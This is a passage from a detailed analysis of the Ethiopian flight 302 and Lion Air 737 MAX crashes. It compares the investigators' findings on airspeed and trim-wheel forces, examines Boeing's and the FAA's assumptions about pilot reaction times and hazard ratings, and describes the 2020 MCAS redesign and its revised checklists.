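The rest of the NTSB's case concerns airspeed, and the BEA agrees with it. The aircraft gained 65 knots in the 38 seconds before the cutout and passed its speed limit 43 seconds later, with the engines still close to take-off thrust. The BEA lists the lack of thrust reduction as a contributing factor. It writes that the speed, together with too little trim, made the forces on both the column and the wheel "unmanageable".

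The EAIB attributes the load on the manual trim wheel to the pull on the column "rather than the airspeed", because in its trials the wheel was extremely hard to turn at 220 knots as well as at 340. It also concludes that speed is not a factor because Boeing's training manual tells pilots to accelerate or decelerate while trimming by hand.

That argument doesn't work, because the load on the jackscrew rises with airspeed as well as with the pull on the column. The EAIB may also have understated the speed. It gives 340 knots for the attempt to turn the trim wheel, which looks like the false reading from the captain's instruments. The airspeed on the right-hand instruments had passed 340 knots half a minute earlier and settled between 360 and 375. At 360 knots, the formula from the rig trials gives a force of about 48 pounds, in the middle of Boeing's range.

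But the EAIB is closer to right about how much slowing down would have helped. With the stabilizer at 2.3 units, the same formula gives a wheel force of about 40 pounds at 300 knots, and about 37 if the crew had somehow stayed at the 267 knots of the first activation. Both are near the most that participants managed on the rig with two hands, and the first officer's hands were often on the column. Reducing thrust would have cut the force needed to turn the wheel by a sixth to a quarter. Five more seconds of electric trim before the cutout would have cut it by about as much.

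Speed probably mattered more at the end, when the thrust was still on and flying faster meant a nose-down movement could turn into a dive sooner.

Several things may explain why nobody reduced thrust. The autothrottle, which sets thrust automatically, should have cut back to climb power at about the moment MCAS first activated. The false reading prevented this, and the display showed only that the autothrottle was still armed. According to the EAIB, Boeing had not mentioned this failure in any of the crew's documents. The captain's speed indications also conflicted. The red and black band that marks dangerous speeds covered his whole speed scale and his stick shaker was warning of a stall, but the speed shown on the scale was too high and rising. After 05:41:21 the overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still active, so he had warnings that he was flying both too slowly and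 too fast.

Both pilots called out the speed several times, so they had noticed it, but they apparently did not trust that number over the other signals. Cutting the power would also have let the nose drop, because the engines hang below the wing. To a crew that could barely hold the nose up, that would have felt like the wrong move.

### Should the crew have dealt with the fault before MCAS?

The BEA's main complaint is about the 76 seconds between the stick shaker and the first activation. It names two procedures the crew should have used.

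The response to a stick shaker is the stall recovery manoeuvre, which pilots know by heart: hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, and lower the nose smoothly. The captain only lowered the nose. Five seconds after the shaker began, an airspeed disagree alert appeared on both displays, followed two seconds later by an altitude disagree alert. The recorder does not log these alerts, so the BEA used calculations and a simulator check to show that they came on. The procedure for them is the unreliable airspeed checklist, in which the crew also disengages the autopilot and autothrottle, then sets 10 degrees of pitch and 80 per cent N1 if the flaps are extended.

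The flight data support this criticism of the crew better than any other. A crew that ran that checklist would have set thrust to 80 per cent by hand, so the broken autothrottle could not have left it at 94. The autopilot would have stayed off, which would have avoided the extra unit of nose-down trim. If everything else had happened the same way, the stabilizer would have been at about 3.3 units at the cutout instead of 2.3, and turning the trim wheel at 340 knots would have taken about 35 pounds of force. MCAS could not have operated at all as long as the crew kept the flaps out while they worked through the problem.

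The EAIB offers an explanation for each omission. The master caution light drew the pilots' eyes up to the panel above the displays, and by the time they looked back the alerts may already have been there, with nothing to mark them as new. Every stall exercise the two men had flown began with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off, and none began with a stick shaker just after take-off. The captain's insistence on the autopilot was consistent with Boeing's training manual, which recommended using automatic flight as much as possible in an abnormal situation.

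The EAIB also suspects that Boeing's November bulletin influenced the captain's decision to try the autopilot. The bulletin described an AOA failure that occurs "during manual flight only", which a pilot could take to mean that engaging the autopilot would end the fault. The phrase was accurate for MCAS, which did not operate with the autopilot on, and the autopilot did keep it off for 33 seconds. But the sensor kept sending wrong values, including to the autopilot. The directive had also listed an autopilot that would not engage as a sign of the fault, and the captain met that sign twice before his third attempt. The EAIB's suggestion is plausible, but there is no evidence of what he was thinking to confirm it.

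It is unclear whether the captain had read the bulletin. Regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required pilot training on them. The BEA objects that Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions only through an electronic system, Logipad, and so could not check whether crews had understood them. The cockpit recording suggests that the first officer, at least, had understood the main point, because he proposed the correct switches 35 seconds after the first activation, with only a few hundred hours of experience. This also counts against the BEA's description of him as overwhelmed and passive, although the BEA says that the EAIB removed passages from the published transcript that would show his difficulties.

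### Was MCAS unrecoverable?

The pilots had trim authority while the trim motor had power, contrary to the EAIB's statement that MCAS "denies trim authority". On flight 302, the captain's second press of the trim switch stopped MCAS in mid-movement and reversed everything the second activation had done. The captain of flight 610 did much the same more than twenty times. Flight 302 could be called "unrecoverable" only from 05:40:38, when the crew gave up electric trim with the stabilizer 2.5 units out of trim. Even then the situation was stable for a while, though the two pilots could not have kept up the physical effort much longer.

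The EAIB has a better case about the information the crew lacked. They knew about the cutout switches and, if they had read the bulletin, the five-second restart. They did not know two facts that decided the flight, which were that the wheel could jam and that they could prevent this by finishing trimming before using the cutout switches. The Air Current's *Vestigial design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* notes that the crew at first did just what Boeing's guidance asked, using the cutout switches and then the hand wheel. After the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines had asked Boeing which task should come first when several alarms sound together, and the EAIB says that Boeing declined to clarify. A crew with a stick shaker, disagreeing airspeeds and a runaway trim had three checklists to choose from.

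The NTSB and the BEA are therefore right that recovery was possible and needed no unusual skill. The pilots only had to keep trimming while the column was heavy and close the throttles when the speed exceeded the limit. The EAIB is also right that the crew had to do this within half a minute, at low height, with a stall warning sounding and a written procedure that put the cutout switches first. The Lion Air 043 crew, with the same fault and a third pilot to help, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach those switches. The flight 302 pilots reached them in about a sixth of that time, and were left with a manual trim wheel they could not turn.

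## Why did Boeing and the FAA rely on the pilots' override?

During the MAX's development, Boeing considered a false MCAS activation and concluded that an ordinary crew would stop one so quickly that MCAS could rely on a single sensor. The FAA accepted this conclusion. Boeing's safety case allowed a pilot about four seconds to respond, a figure that came from the FAA's own guidance. The crew of flight 302 cut power to the trim motor 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer.

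### What Boeing assumed about crews

Boeing told the Indonesian investigators that it made the same four assumptions about flight control failures on all its models. satcom.guru quotes them from the KNKT report:

1. Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
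3. The crew immediately relieves any extra force on the controls by trimming, or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight condition.
4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing's case relied mainly on the assumption that pilots would trim immediately and fully. Its engineers and test pilots therefore judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than a single one. That judgement does not hold if the pilot trims only part of the way.

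*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, uses internal emails to show that some people at Boeing saw that pilots could end up fighting MCAS. On 13 June 2016, a Boeing test pilot found MCAS working against his trim in a low-speed manoeuvre. One engineer asked whether this was a safety matter. A colleague thought not, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". When another engineer asked what a faulty AOA reading would do, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

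Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign. They reasoned that a false AOA reading would also set off other systems, such as the stick shaker, and that MCAS was a small concern in comparison. On the accident flights, those other alarms divided the crews' attention while the stabilizer moved.

### From four seconds to ten

The four seconds consist of one second to recognise a fault and three to react. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees a second, the stabilizer moves

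4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

in that time. The elevator can offset that much, so Boeing's conclusion holds if the pilot is on time. For a slower pilot the mistrim after *t* seconds is 0.27*t*, until MCAS reaches its limit of 2.5 degrees at 9.3 seconds.

| Time before the pilot trims | Mistrim | Thumb switches to undo it | Hand wheel to undo it | Estimated force on the wheel at 340 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
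| 3 s | 0.81 degrees | 4 s | 12 turns | 29 lb |
| 4 s | 1.08 degrees | 5 s | 16 turns | 31 lb |
| 8 s | 2.16 degrees | 11 s | 32 turns | 41 lb |
| 10 s | 2.5 degrees | 12.5 s | 37 turns | 44 lb |
| Two full activations, no trimming | 5.0 degrees | 25 s | 75 turns | Outside the range of the trials |

The forces come from the formula fitted earlier to the Ethiopian rig trials. They apply to a crew that reaches 340 knots with the aircraft still mistrimmed, as flight 302's crew did.

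A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond to MCAS faces more than twice the mistrim of one who takes four. If the pilots did not trim at all, two full MCAS activations would move the stabilizer from its level-flight position to its nose-down stop.

The JATR also warned that the force needed to turn the hand wheel could become significant if a pilot exceeded the assumed reaction time by a reasonable margin, especially at high speed. Boeing's own tests treated the thumb switches as the main way to stop a runaway, so a crew that moved the cutout switches first was following a sequence Boeing had not tested. The JATR wanted the FAA to treat moving the cutout switches first as a foreseeable crew error, and to emphasize trimming electrically first more strongly in the checklist.

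The four-second figure was about right for pulling on the column, which both Lion Air crews did within two or three seconds. Trimming took longer, ten seconds at the first activation on flight 610 and about fourteen on flight 302. The flight data therefore support Lemme's objection that Boeing allowed no more time for pulling and trimming together than it had always allowed for pulling alone.

### Where the four seconds came from

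FAA guidance tells test pilots who simulate a failure to wait at least three seconds after recognising it before starting to recover. The delay makes the test harder, because test pilots know what is about to fail and what to do about it. Manufacturers then used the same figure to predict how quickly an airline pilot would respond to an unexpected failure.

The JATR found no studies to support the three-second figure, which it traced to guidance from 1968, when crews had to watch their autopilots constantly. Equipment has since become more reliable, so pilots have less reason to watch it so closely. The guidance also asked manufacturers to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

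The available evidence points to longer response times. The JATR cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. FAA studies with private and other general aviation pilots found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes, though those pilots are less comparable to an airline crew. The House committee cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation that concluded pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a startling event, a range that includes Flight 302's 38 seconds.

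Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the NG. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of flight 302 went straight to it as a new pilot.

### The out-of-trim test in rule 25.255

A separate FAA rule, section 25.255, requires manufacturers to show that pilots can still control an aircraft that is out of trim. The manufacturer trims the aircraft for cruise, then moves the stabilizer for three seconds at its normal rate, or uses another condition in the rule if that gives a larger mistrim. From an overspeed in a dive, the pilot must then be able to pull at least 1.5 g with no more than 125 pounds of force.

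For the MAX, Boeing used the rate of the thumb switches with the flaps up, 0.2 degrees a second:

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 units.

Testing at the thumb-switch rate was cautious for the NG, since the autopilot trims more slowly than the thumb switches. MCAS trimmed faster than both, at 0.27 degrees a second. In three seconds it could move the stabilizer 0.81 units, about a third more than the thumb switches would, and a single full activation at low speed moved it 2.5 units. The JATR criticised Boeing for not testing at the MCAS rate even though a failure could move the stabilizer that fast.

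Using the faster rate would have corrected only a small part of the problem. The rule was written for sudden upsets, and it sets the same three seconds for every system, whatever its alarms. An aircraft that passes at 0.81 units of trim could still be uncontrollable at 2.5 units. The JATR asked the FAA to reconsider the three seconds for automatic trim, where safety depends on a pilot noticing the fault.

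### How Boeing classified the hazard

Safety engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A catastrophic failure is one likely to kill many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as major in the normal flight envelope, which covers ordinary flying, and as hazardous in the operational flight envelope, a wider range of conditions that includes steep, high-speed turns.

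A hazardous failure may happen no more than once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Boeing took credit for the fact that airliners rarely fly outside the normal envelope, and put the chance of that at one in a thousand. With *p* for the hourly rate of false activations, the requirement became

*p* × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The credit for the pilots' override loosened the limit for a hazardous failure from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The limit for a major failure is stricter, at 10⁻⁵, so the hazardous rating no longer constrained the design. Boeing estimated the rate of wrong AOA readings at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, so a single sensor just met the limit for a major failure.

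Without credit for the pilots' override, a single sensor would have missed the target by a factor of a hundred. Rating the failure as hazardous in ordinary flight would have had the same effect. Two sensors that failed independently would both be wrong in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours, which would have easily met the target. Correcting either judgement would have forced Boeing to use the second sensor, which the aircraft already had.

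The credit has some justification, because multiplying the probabilities of a sensor fault and a steep turn gives the chance of both at once if the two are unrelated. The JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from a method for choosing flight test cases, and that manufacturers do not normally use it in system safety calculations. But both crashes began in an ordinary climb, where Boeing had rated the failure as only major, so that rating was the more basic mistake.

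The rating rested on simulator sessions from 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing simulated only the stabilizer's movement, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. They did not face the stick shaker, conflicting airspeeds or other effects of a failed AOA sensor. The House committee quotes the NTSB's conclusion that Boeing had never tested how those alarms together would affect a crew's choice of procedure.

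In March 2016 Boeing raised the MCAS limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed but did not simulate a false activation to the new limit with pilots. According to KNKT, one reason was that the stabilizer would not reach the limit in three seconds, the assumed pilot reaction time. This reasoning was circular because Boeing used an assumption about how fast pilots react to decide that it did not need to test their reactions. The JATR found no documented safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software that included the low-speed values.

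### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

One of the 2012 sessions had already given reason to doubt that pilots would always override a failure quickly. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer wrote to colleagues about a simulated stabilizer runaway in a wind-up turn. One pilot, working with another crew member, recognised it and reacted in about four seconds. A second pilot took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and called the failure "catastrophic".

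The engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would respond fast enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and raise the rating to catastrophic. Boeing kept the hazardous rating for that condition, relying on "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". It later left MCAS out of the manuals, so they did not give pilots the knowledge of the system that the engineer had assumed.

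According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last of them more than a year after the MAX entered service. The company has found no record that it gave any of them to the FAA. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, told the committee he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview in 2020.

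The test is narrower than the committee's account suggests. It involved a steep turn and a runaway that continued until the pilot stopped it, and the pilot was concerned that the aircraft could not be kept from overspeeding. A single MCAS activation in a gentle climb is less severe and stops by itself. Two pilots are also too few to show how long an average pilot takes to respond. But Boeing's case required practically every crew to respond in time, and one of the two test pilots in the simulator had not.

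When the JATR used Boeing's engineering simulator in 2019, the trim wheel did not have realistic resistance. If this was also true in 2012, a pilot who fell behind in the simulator and reached for the wheel would have found it easier to turn than in the airplane.

### What reached the FAA

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those as well. Boeing sent its hazard assessment as a summary, without the detailed assumptions about pilots, and so late that the FAA could no longer influence the design.

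The review rules also did not require Boeing to examine how the AOA sensors affected MCAS. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer examines what has changed and what the change affects. The AOA sensors were the same as on the NG, and MCAS did not affect them.

Aircraft use the stabilizer for trim, but MCAS used it to change how the column felt. The JATR believes that if FAA specialists had understood this, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on the new use, and that paper would probably have identified that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. This judgement is reasonable because the elevator's balance equation shows the limit once the analysis includes how far MCAS can move the stabilizer.

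### The months between the crashes

The FAA carried out a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, and issued its emergency directive two days later. It called the directive an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. In the meantime the aircraft kept flying, and its safety depended on the assumption that pilots would override the system, which had failed in the Lion Air crash.

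Flight 043 made relying on the pilots' override look reasonable. Its crew had landed without knowing that MCAS existed, so it was natural to infer that an average crew with written instructions would manage. But that crew had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, which was also evidence that crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS stayed as it was. The agency did not regard that as a reason to ground the aircraft, because it expected Boeing to change the software well before the end of that period. Under the FAA's process, officials compare the risk during the months before a fix with a permitted level. The directive therefore had to keep the risk low until Boeing finished the fix, which it could do only if crews followed it correctly.

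The FAA had seen this kind of measure fail before. In 2005 a Helios Airways 737 crashed after its crew misunderstood a cabin pressure warning. The FAA then ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector later rode with a 737 crew from a major US airline who did not put on their masks when the horn sounded. In 2008 the agency also required crews to brief the procedure before the first flight of the day.

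Based on this case, the JATR suggested similar briefings for procedures ordered after a fatal crash. It also suggested that the FAA cut the permitted risk to between 10 and 25 per cent of the normal level once an aircraft type has crashed for a given reason. The normal limit suits defects found in a workshop but is too loose for this one, which had already caused a crash that killed 189 people.

The FAA deleted mention of MCAS from the draft directive. Stephen Dickson, who later became its administrator, explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency, and that the agency wanted them to recognise a runaway instead of troubleshooting MCAS. But Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS, and that the signs of this failure differed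 significantly from those of an ordinary runaway. Dickson's concern was sensible for the first seconds of an emergency, but pilots read directives on the ground, where they had time to learn why the trim would start again.

Boeing could also have switched MCAS off, as Lemme argues. The MAX would no longer have met the rules on column force, but the JATR saw nothing unsafe without MCAS in a short simulator session of high-speed turns. Boeing's flights with the whole speed trim system off, up to about 2 g, showed nothing unsafe either. The safety of low-speed stalls without MCAS was less certain. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speed after finding the aircraft's stall behaviour unacceptable, and the JATR asked the FAA to review that behaviour. An interim ban on MCAS might therefore have needed some flight testing first. However, airline pilots seldom approach a stall, while a false AOA reading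 could occur on any flight.

### Boeing's and the FAA's defence

Boeing said in its defence that it had followed the rules and treated the pilot as part of the design. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the MCAS "function and trained pilot are part of the system", and that a single sensor was therefore not a single point of failure. He added that, "rightly or wrongly", this was how Boeing and the FAA had certified the aircraft. In its answers to the House committee, Boeing said its experts had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activations and decided that crews could manage them with well-understood techniques.

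Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, took the same position a year later. Committee staff asked him whether the single sensor and the missing risk assessment had raised serious red flags after the Lion Air crash. He said they had not, because the design philosophy "was based on pilot intervention and action". An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the regulations.

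The best support for relying on the pilots' override is the record of earlier failures. Lemme counts 30 cases in 18 years in which an AOA sensor on a Boeing aircraft gave a falsely high reading, none of which led to a significant incident before MCAS. Crews had coped with the stick shaker and the conflicting airspeeds. But a false reading did not move the stabilizer on those aircraft, so the record doesn't show that pilots could handle the alarms and unwanted stabilizer movement together.

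Boeing also did not follow its own method. The JATR found that Boeing had instructed its engineers to eliminate a hazard, or reduce it through design or warnings, before relying on the pilot. For MCAS, Boeing made pilot action the main protection from the start. It hid little of this reasoning from its own engineers, and Lemme, who blames the company heavily, thinks it documented its method and assumptions openly. The ten-second result is the most important exception because the FAA never had the chance to consider it.

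### What the FAA has changed since

For the MAX, the FAA stopped accepting the argument that pilots would react in time. As a condition of the aircraft's return to service, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The requirement also applied beyond MCAS. The FAA and Boeing found an extremely unlikely flight control computer fault that also needed prompt action from the pilots, and Boeing had to remove that dependence too.

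The general rules took longer to revise. In 2001, a working group recommended changes to section 25.1309, which covers the safety of aircraft systems. The JATR complained that the delay in adopting them let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". In August 2024, the FAA revised 25.1309 together with 25.671, which covers flight controls. The new 25.1309 explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure is. Manufacturers generally have to meet the rules in force when they apply for approval, so the change mainly affects later designs.

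The 2024 text would not by itself have ruled out MCAS, because the ban covers failures that end in catastrophe and Boeing had rated a false activation as major, assuming that the pilot would trim within seconds. A manufacturer that made the same assumption today could reach the same rating.

To address that assumption, the JATR asked the FAA to require validated recognition and reaction times for each failure, with all its accompanying alarms, and to have test pilots wait that long before recovering. It also wanted ordinary airline captains and first officers with a range of experience to help assess training. For MCAS, that would have meant putting an unwarned crew through a simulated sensor failure soon after take-off, with the stick shaker running and the full 2.5 degrees of movement.

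## What did the 2020 redesign change, and what did it leave as it was?

In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again, after a 22-month review that took, by the FAA's count, more than 60,000 hours of staff time. Most of Boeing's changes were to software. The FAA's directive required operators to install new programs in the flight control computers and cockpit displays, reroute some trim wiring, adopt new checklists, test both AOA sensors, and make a readiness flight with each aircraft before returning it to service.

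The redesign did not change the pilots' controls. The column still could not stop MCAS while MCAS was moving the stabilizer, the two cutout switches still cut off all electric trim together, and the trim wheel still took about 15 turns per unit of trim.

### Comparing the two sensors

Each FCC now reads the AOA sensors on both sides of the nose and compares the two readings once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the FCC shuts down MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. The master caution and SPEED TRIM FAIL lights come on, and the airline may not dispatch the aircraft again until mechanics have repaired the fault. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

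On flight 302 the left sensor read 74.5 degrees. That differs by far more than 5.5 degrees from any reading the right sensor could have given in normal flight, so the new software would have shut MCAS down soon after the flaps came up. The crew would still have had to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds, but only they and the autopilot could have moved the stabilizer.

A smaller error or an oscillating reading can stay within the 5.5-degree limit. The FCC handles these with a filter called middle value select, which takes the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output, discards the highest and lowest, and passes the remaining value to MCAS. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 4 degrees while the right one swings between 0 and 8. If the previous output was 4, the middle value stays at 4 throughout the swing, so the oscillation does not reach MCAS.

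Commenters on the draft directive worried about a fixed error, such as one sensor always reading 5 degrees too high. The FAA replied that it had tested this case and found it safe. This is probably because the filter outputs the middle value of the two sensor readings and its own previous output. When the angle of attack is rising, the previous output is below both readings, so the filter outputs the lower reading. A sensor that reads too high therefore cannot start MCAS early. It can delay the end of an activation, because the filter outputs the higher reading when the angle is falling.

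The sensor comparison has one exception. If a sensor's electrical circuit breaks, the air data computer marks that sensor's data as invalid, and MCAS keeps running on the other sensor for the rest of the flight. The British pilots' union BALPA and the Turkish regulator were among those who asked for a stricter rule. The FAA answered that a second, undetected failure on the same flight was extremely improbable, and that MCAS would act only once if it happened. The FAA is probably right about the risk, but the choice is odd because the FAA says in the same document that the aircraft flies safely without MCAS, so switching it off after any sensor failure would have lost little. The FAA's technical summary says the design also preserves speed trim.

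The new display software also fixed a separate pilot message, AOA DISAGREE, which appears when the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The message was standard on the NG, and Boeing had meant it to be standard on the MAX, but mistakenly tied it to an optional gauge, so it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen the gauge. Commenters noticed that when the readings differ by between 5.5 and 10 degrees, the FCC would switch MCAS off but the message would not appear. The FAA explained that the message has a higher threshold because it must also work at low speed, where flying slightly sideways makes the readings differ more.

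### One activation and a limit

Boeing removed the five-second restart that followed each press of the thumb switches. MCAS now resets only after the AOA reading falls well below the level that triggers it.

The thumb switches still interrupt MCAS. When the pilot lets go, MCAS may continue if the reading is still high and rising, but its movements in one high-AOA event cannot add up to more than 2.5 degrees. A worked example, at a speed where the full 2.5 degrees is available:

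1. MCAS moves the stabilizer 1.5 degrees nose-down.
2. The pilot trims 1 degree nose-up, which leaves the stabilizer 0.5 degrees below where it started.
3. MCAS resumes. It has 1 degree of its allowance left, so the stabilizer can go no lower than 1.5 degrees below the start.
4. The angle of attack falls. MCAS gives back the 1 degree it moved since the pilot last trimmed, and the stabilizer returns to the position the pilot had chosen.

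On the original software, step 3 could have added another 2.5 degrees, and so could every later press of the switches.

Boeing also changed what counts as the start of a high-AOA event. The reading now has to rise from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. On flight 302, the left reading was high before the crew retracted the flaps, and it stayed high. If the software works as the FAA describes, this rule would have kept MCAS from starting even without the comparison of the two sensors.

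The next protection is a limit on total movement. The FCC records where the stabilizer was when MCAS first acted and disables both MCAS and speed trim if the stabilizer gets too far from that position. In the notation used earlier, the pilot can hold the nose with the column as long as the mistrim *m* is less than *k* × *e*max, the most that the elevator can offset. Boeing picked a limit *L* so that

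*L* < *k* × *e*max,

with enough elevator left over to manoeuvre. The record of the starting position clears after a minute of autopilot flight, or after five minutes of flying by hand below the MCAS threshold. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to come into play, given the other changes.

*L* measures movement from the starting position, which can differ from mistrim. Flight 302 was already about 1.3 units out of trim when MCAS first acted. Boeing's margin has to cover initial mistrim like this as well as whatever MCAS adds. The FAA's summary describes the limit but gives no value for *L*, so outsiders cannot check how large the margin is.

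### Computers that check each other

When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the trim system, they found that a fault in a single chip could make the flight control computer (FCC) send a false trim command. Comparing the sensors would not catch this fault, because it is in the computer and the input data may be correct.

Boeing's answer was to make each FCC watch the other:

- The FCC that isn't in control takes in the same data as the one that is, and works out for itself what the trim command should be.
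- Each FCC compares the commands that both are sending with its own calculation.
- If they disagree for a total of one second, the FCC that has detected the error takes over speed trim and blocks the other's trim commands.
- If the faulty FCC was flying the autopilot, the autopilot disconnects with its usual warning.

A false command that lasts one second at MCAS's rate moves the stabilizer 0.27 degrees, or about four turns of the trim wheel. The pilot can undo that with a short press of the thumb switches.

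Because both computers use the same data, this monitor can detect a calculation error but not a wrong sensor reading. The 5.5-degree comparison detects wrong readings, so the aircraft needs both protections. The monitor is also off during some automatic landings, when both autopilot channels operate together.

Boeing added a smaller check inside each FCC, which has two processors. One calculates trim commands, and the second can now block a command that opposes the elevator's position by more than a set amount. This duplicates the function of the column cutout switches in software, with a slightly wider threshold so that it acts only if the mechanical switch fails. The second processor also blocks the MCAS Engage signal, which bypasses the aft column switch, unless the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. During a genuine MCAS command, however, the software cutout does not block the trim,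 and neither does the mechanical one.

| Fault | Original software | Redesigned software |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor stuck at a false high reading | Repeated activations, up to 2.5 degrees each | None; MCAS and speed trim shut down |
| Both sensors falsely high by the same amount | Repeated activations | At most one activation |
| One FCC miscalculates and commands trim | Runaway until the pilots stop it | The other FCC blocks it after about one second |
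| A thumb switch sticks | Column cutout stops the stabilizer | No change |

### From a deadline for the pilots to a limit on the software

The FAA is blunter than Boeing was about how much the original design depended on pilots. It writes that after a false activation, control of the aircraft depended on crews responding in a relatively short time, either by using long, continuous presses of the electric trim instead of several short ones or by running the runaway checklist.

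Boeing asked the FAA to clarify the word "timeliness" in the draft, arguing that every abnormal event calls for some timeliness from the crew. The FAA kept its wording because its concern was which controls the pilots needed. With the new software, the column alone is enough after any foreseeable failure, and pilots no longer need to use other controls within a few seconds.

The change can be put in symbols. Let *t* be the number of seconds for which MCAS has moved the stabilizer without the crew undoing it. On the original aircraft, the pilots could hold the nose only while

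0.27 × *t* < *k* × *e*max,

so everything depended on *t*, and the crew determined *t*. On the redesigned aircraft the movement stops at *L* however long the crew take. A slow crew and a quick one face the same worst case.

The new software still allows one full MCAS activation if both sensors fail in the same way, and holding the column afterward takes significant force. The FAA says its tests confirmed that pilots can control a single activation with the column, the trim switches or both, without exceptional strength. The trim switches still work in this case, so pilots can use them to reduce the force on the column.

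The other qualification is the artificial feel system, which makes the column heavier when a sensor falsely indicates a stall. One commenter asked for a way to disable it. The FAA replied that the feel system doesn't move the stabilizer and so was unrelated to the unsafe condition, but that its tests had accounted for the system. Pilots with a failed sensor could therefore still feel a heavier column, as the crew of flight 302 did, but without the stabilizer also pushing the nose down.

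### What stayed in the cockpit

Two commenters asked for column cutout switches more like those of earlier 737s. The FAA replied that the earlier switches would stop MCAS from working, which was the original reason for the bypass. The redesign reduced the chance that the bypass opens by mistake. A single false sensor reading used to be enough to open it, but now both readings have to be high or the computers' checks have to fail.

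Other commenters asked about the NG, whose speed trim also runs on one FCC at a time. The FAA saw no need to change the system, because the NG's column cutout works all the time and "effectively" protects the aircraft against a false trim command, as Lemme had argued.

"Numerous commenters", whom the FAA does not name, asked for the two cutout switches to have separate functions again, as on earlier 737s, so that a pilot could turn off MCAS and keep the thumb switches. The FAA declined. It said that when the new software detects a fault, MCAS stops by itself, the thumb switches keep working, and the pilots don't need to use the cutout switches. If they do use them, they can still trim with the wheel, and the FAA had found the force needed to turn it acceptable.

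This answer works well for a failed sensor. The software now produces the same result as moving only the AUTOPILOT switch on an NG, with automatic trim off and the thumb switches working, and the crew does not have to choose a switch under pressure. The answer is weaker for a runaway that the software does not recognise, because a MAX crew would then move the switches and be left with only the hand wheel, as before. The FAA also turned down a request for a separate switch to turn MCAS off, for the same reasons.

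The only hardware change to the trim system was to its wiring; the trim wheel and its cables stayed as they were. The wires that arm the trim motor ran too close to the wires that control it, and a short circuit joining both to a 28-volt wire could have caused a runaway. Boeing separated them in 12 areas of the aircraft. The MAX had to meet the 2007 rule on wire separation from the start, though earlier 737s did not have to. One commenter argued that a continuous runaway was a different problem from repeated MCAS activations and that a checklist could deal with it. The FAA replied that the aircraft did not comply with the rule.

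### The new checklists

Boeing revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual. The runaway stabilizer checklist changed most, and three of its changes match what went wrong on the accident flights.

The old description covered only continuous movement, so it did not fit flight 610. The new one also covers movement "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions".

The runaway stabilizer procedure now covers airspeed, and pilots must memorize the instruction to control pitch with the column and airspeed with the thrust levers. The version the crew of flight 302 had did not include a step to reduce thrust.

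The next memory step is to use electric trim to reduce the force on the column. The 2018 directive gave this advice only in a note. Under the new wording, pilots trim until the column is light. They move both switches to CUTOUT only if the runaway continues, and the last step is to grasp and hold the trim wheel.

The checklist also has a note that flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn. Boeing added a similar note to the Stabilizer Trim Inoperative checklist and made that checklist's advice on trimming by hand more prominent.

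Airlines for America, which represents US airlines, and the Southwest pilots' union thought the runaway checklist had too many steps to memorise and suggested merging some. The FAA refused, saying that the crew would have to do the same things either way and that putting several actions in one step makes it easier to forget one.

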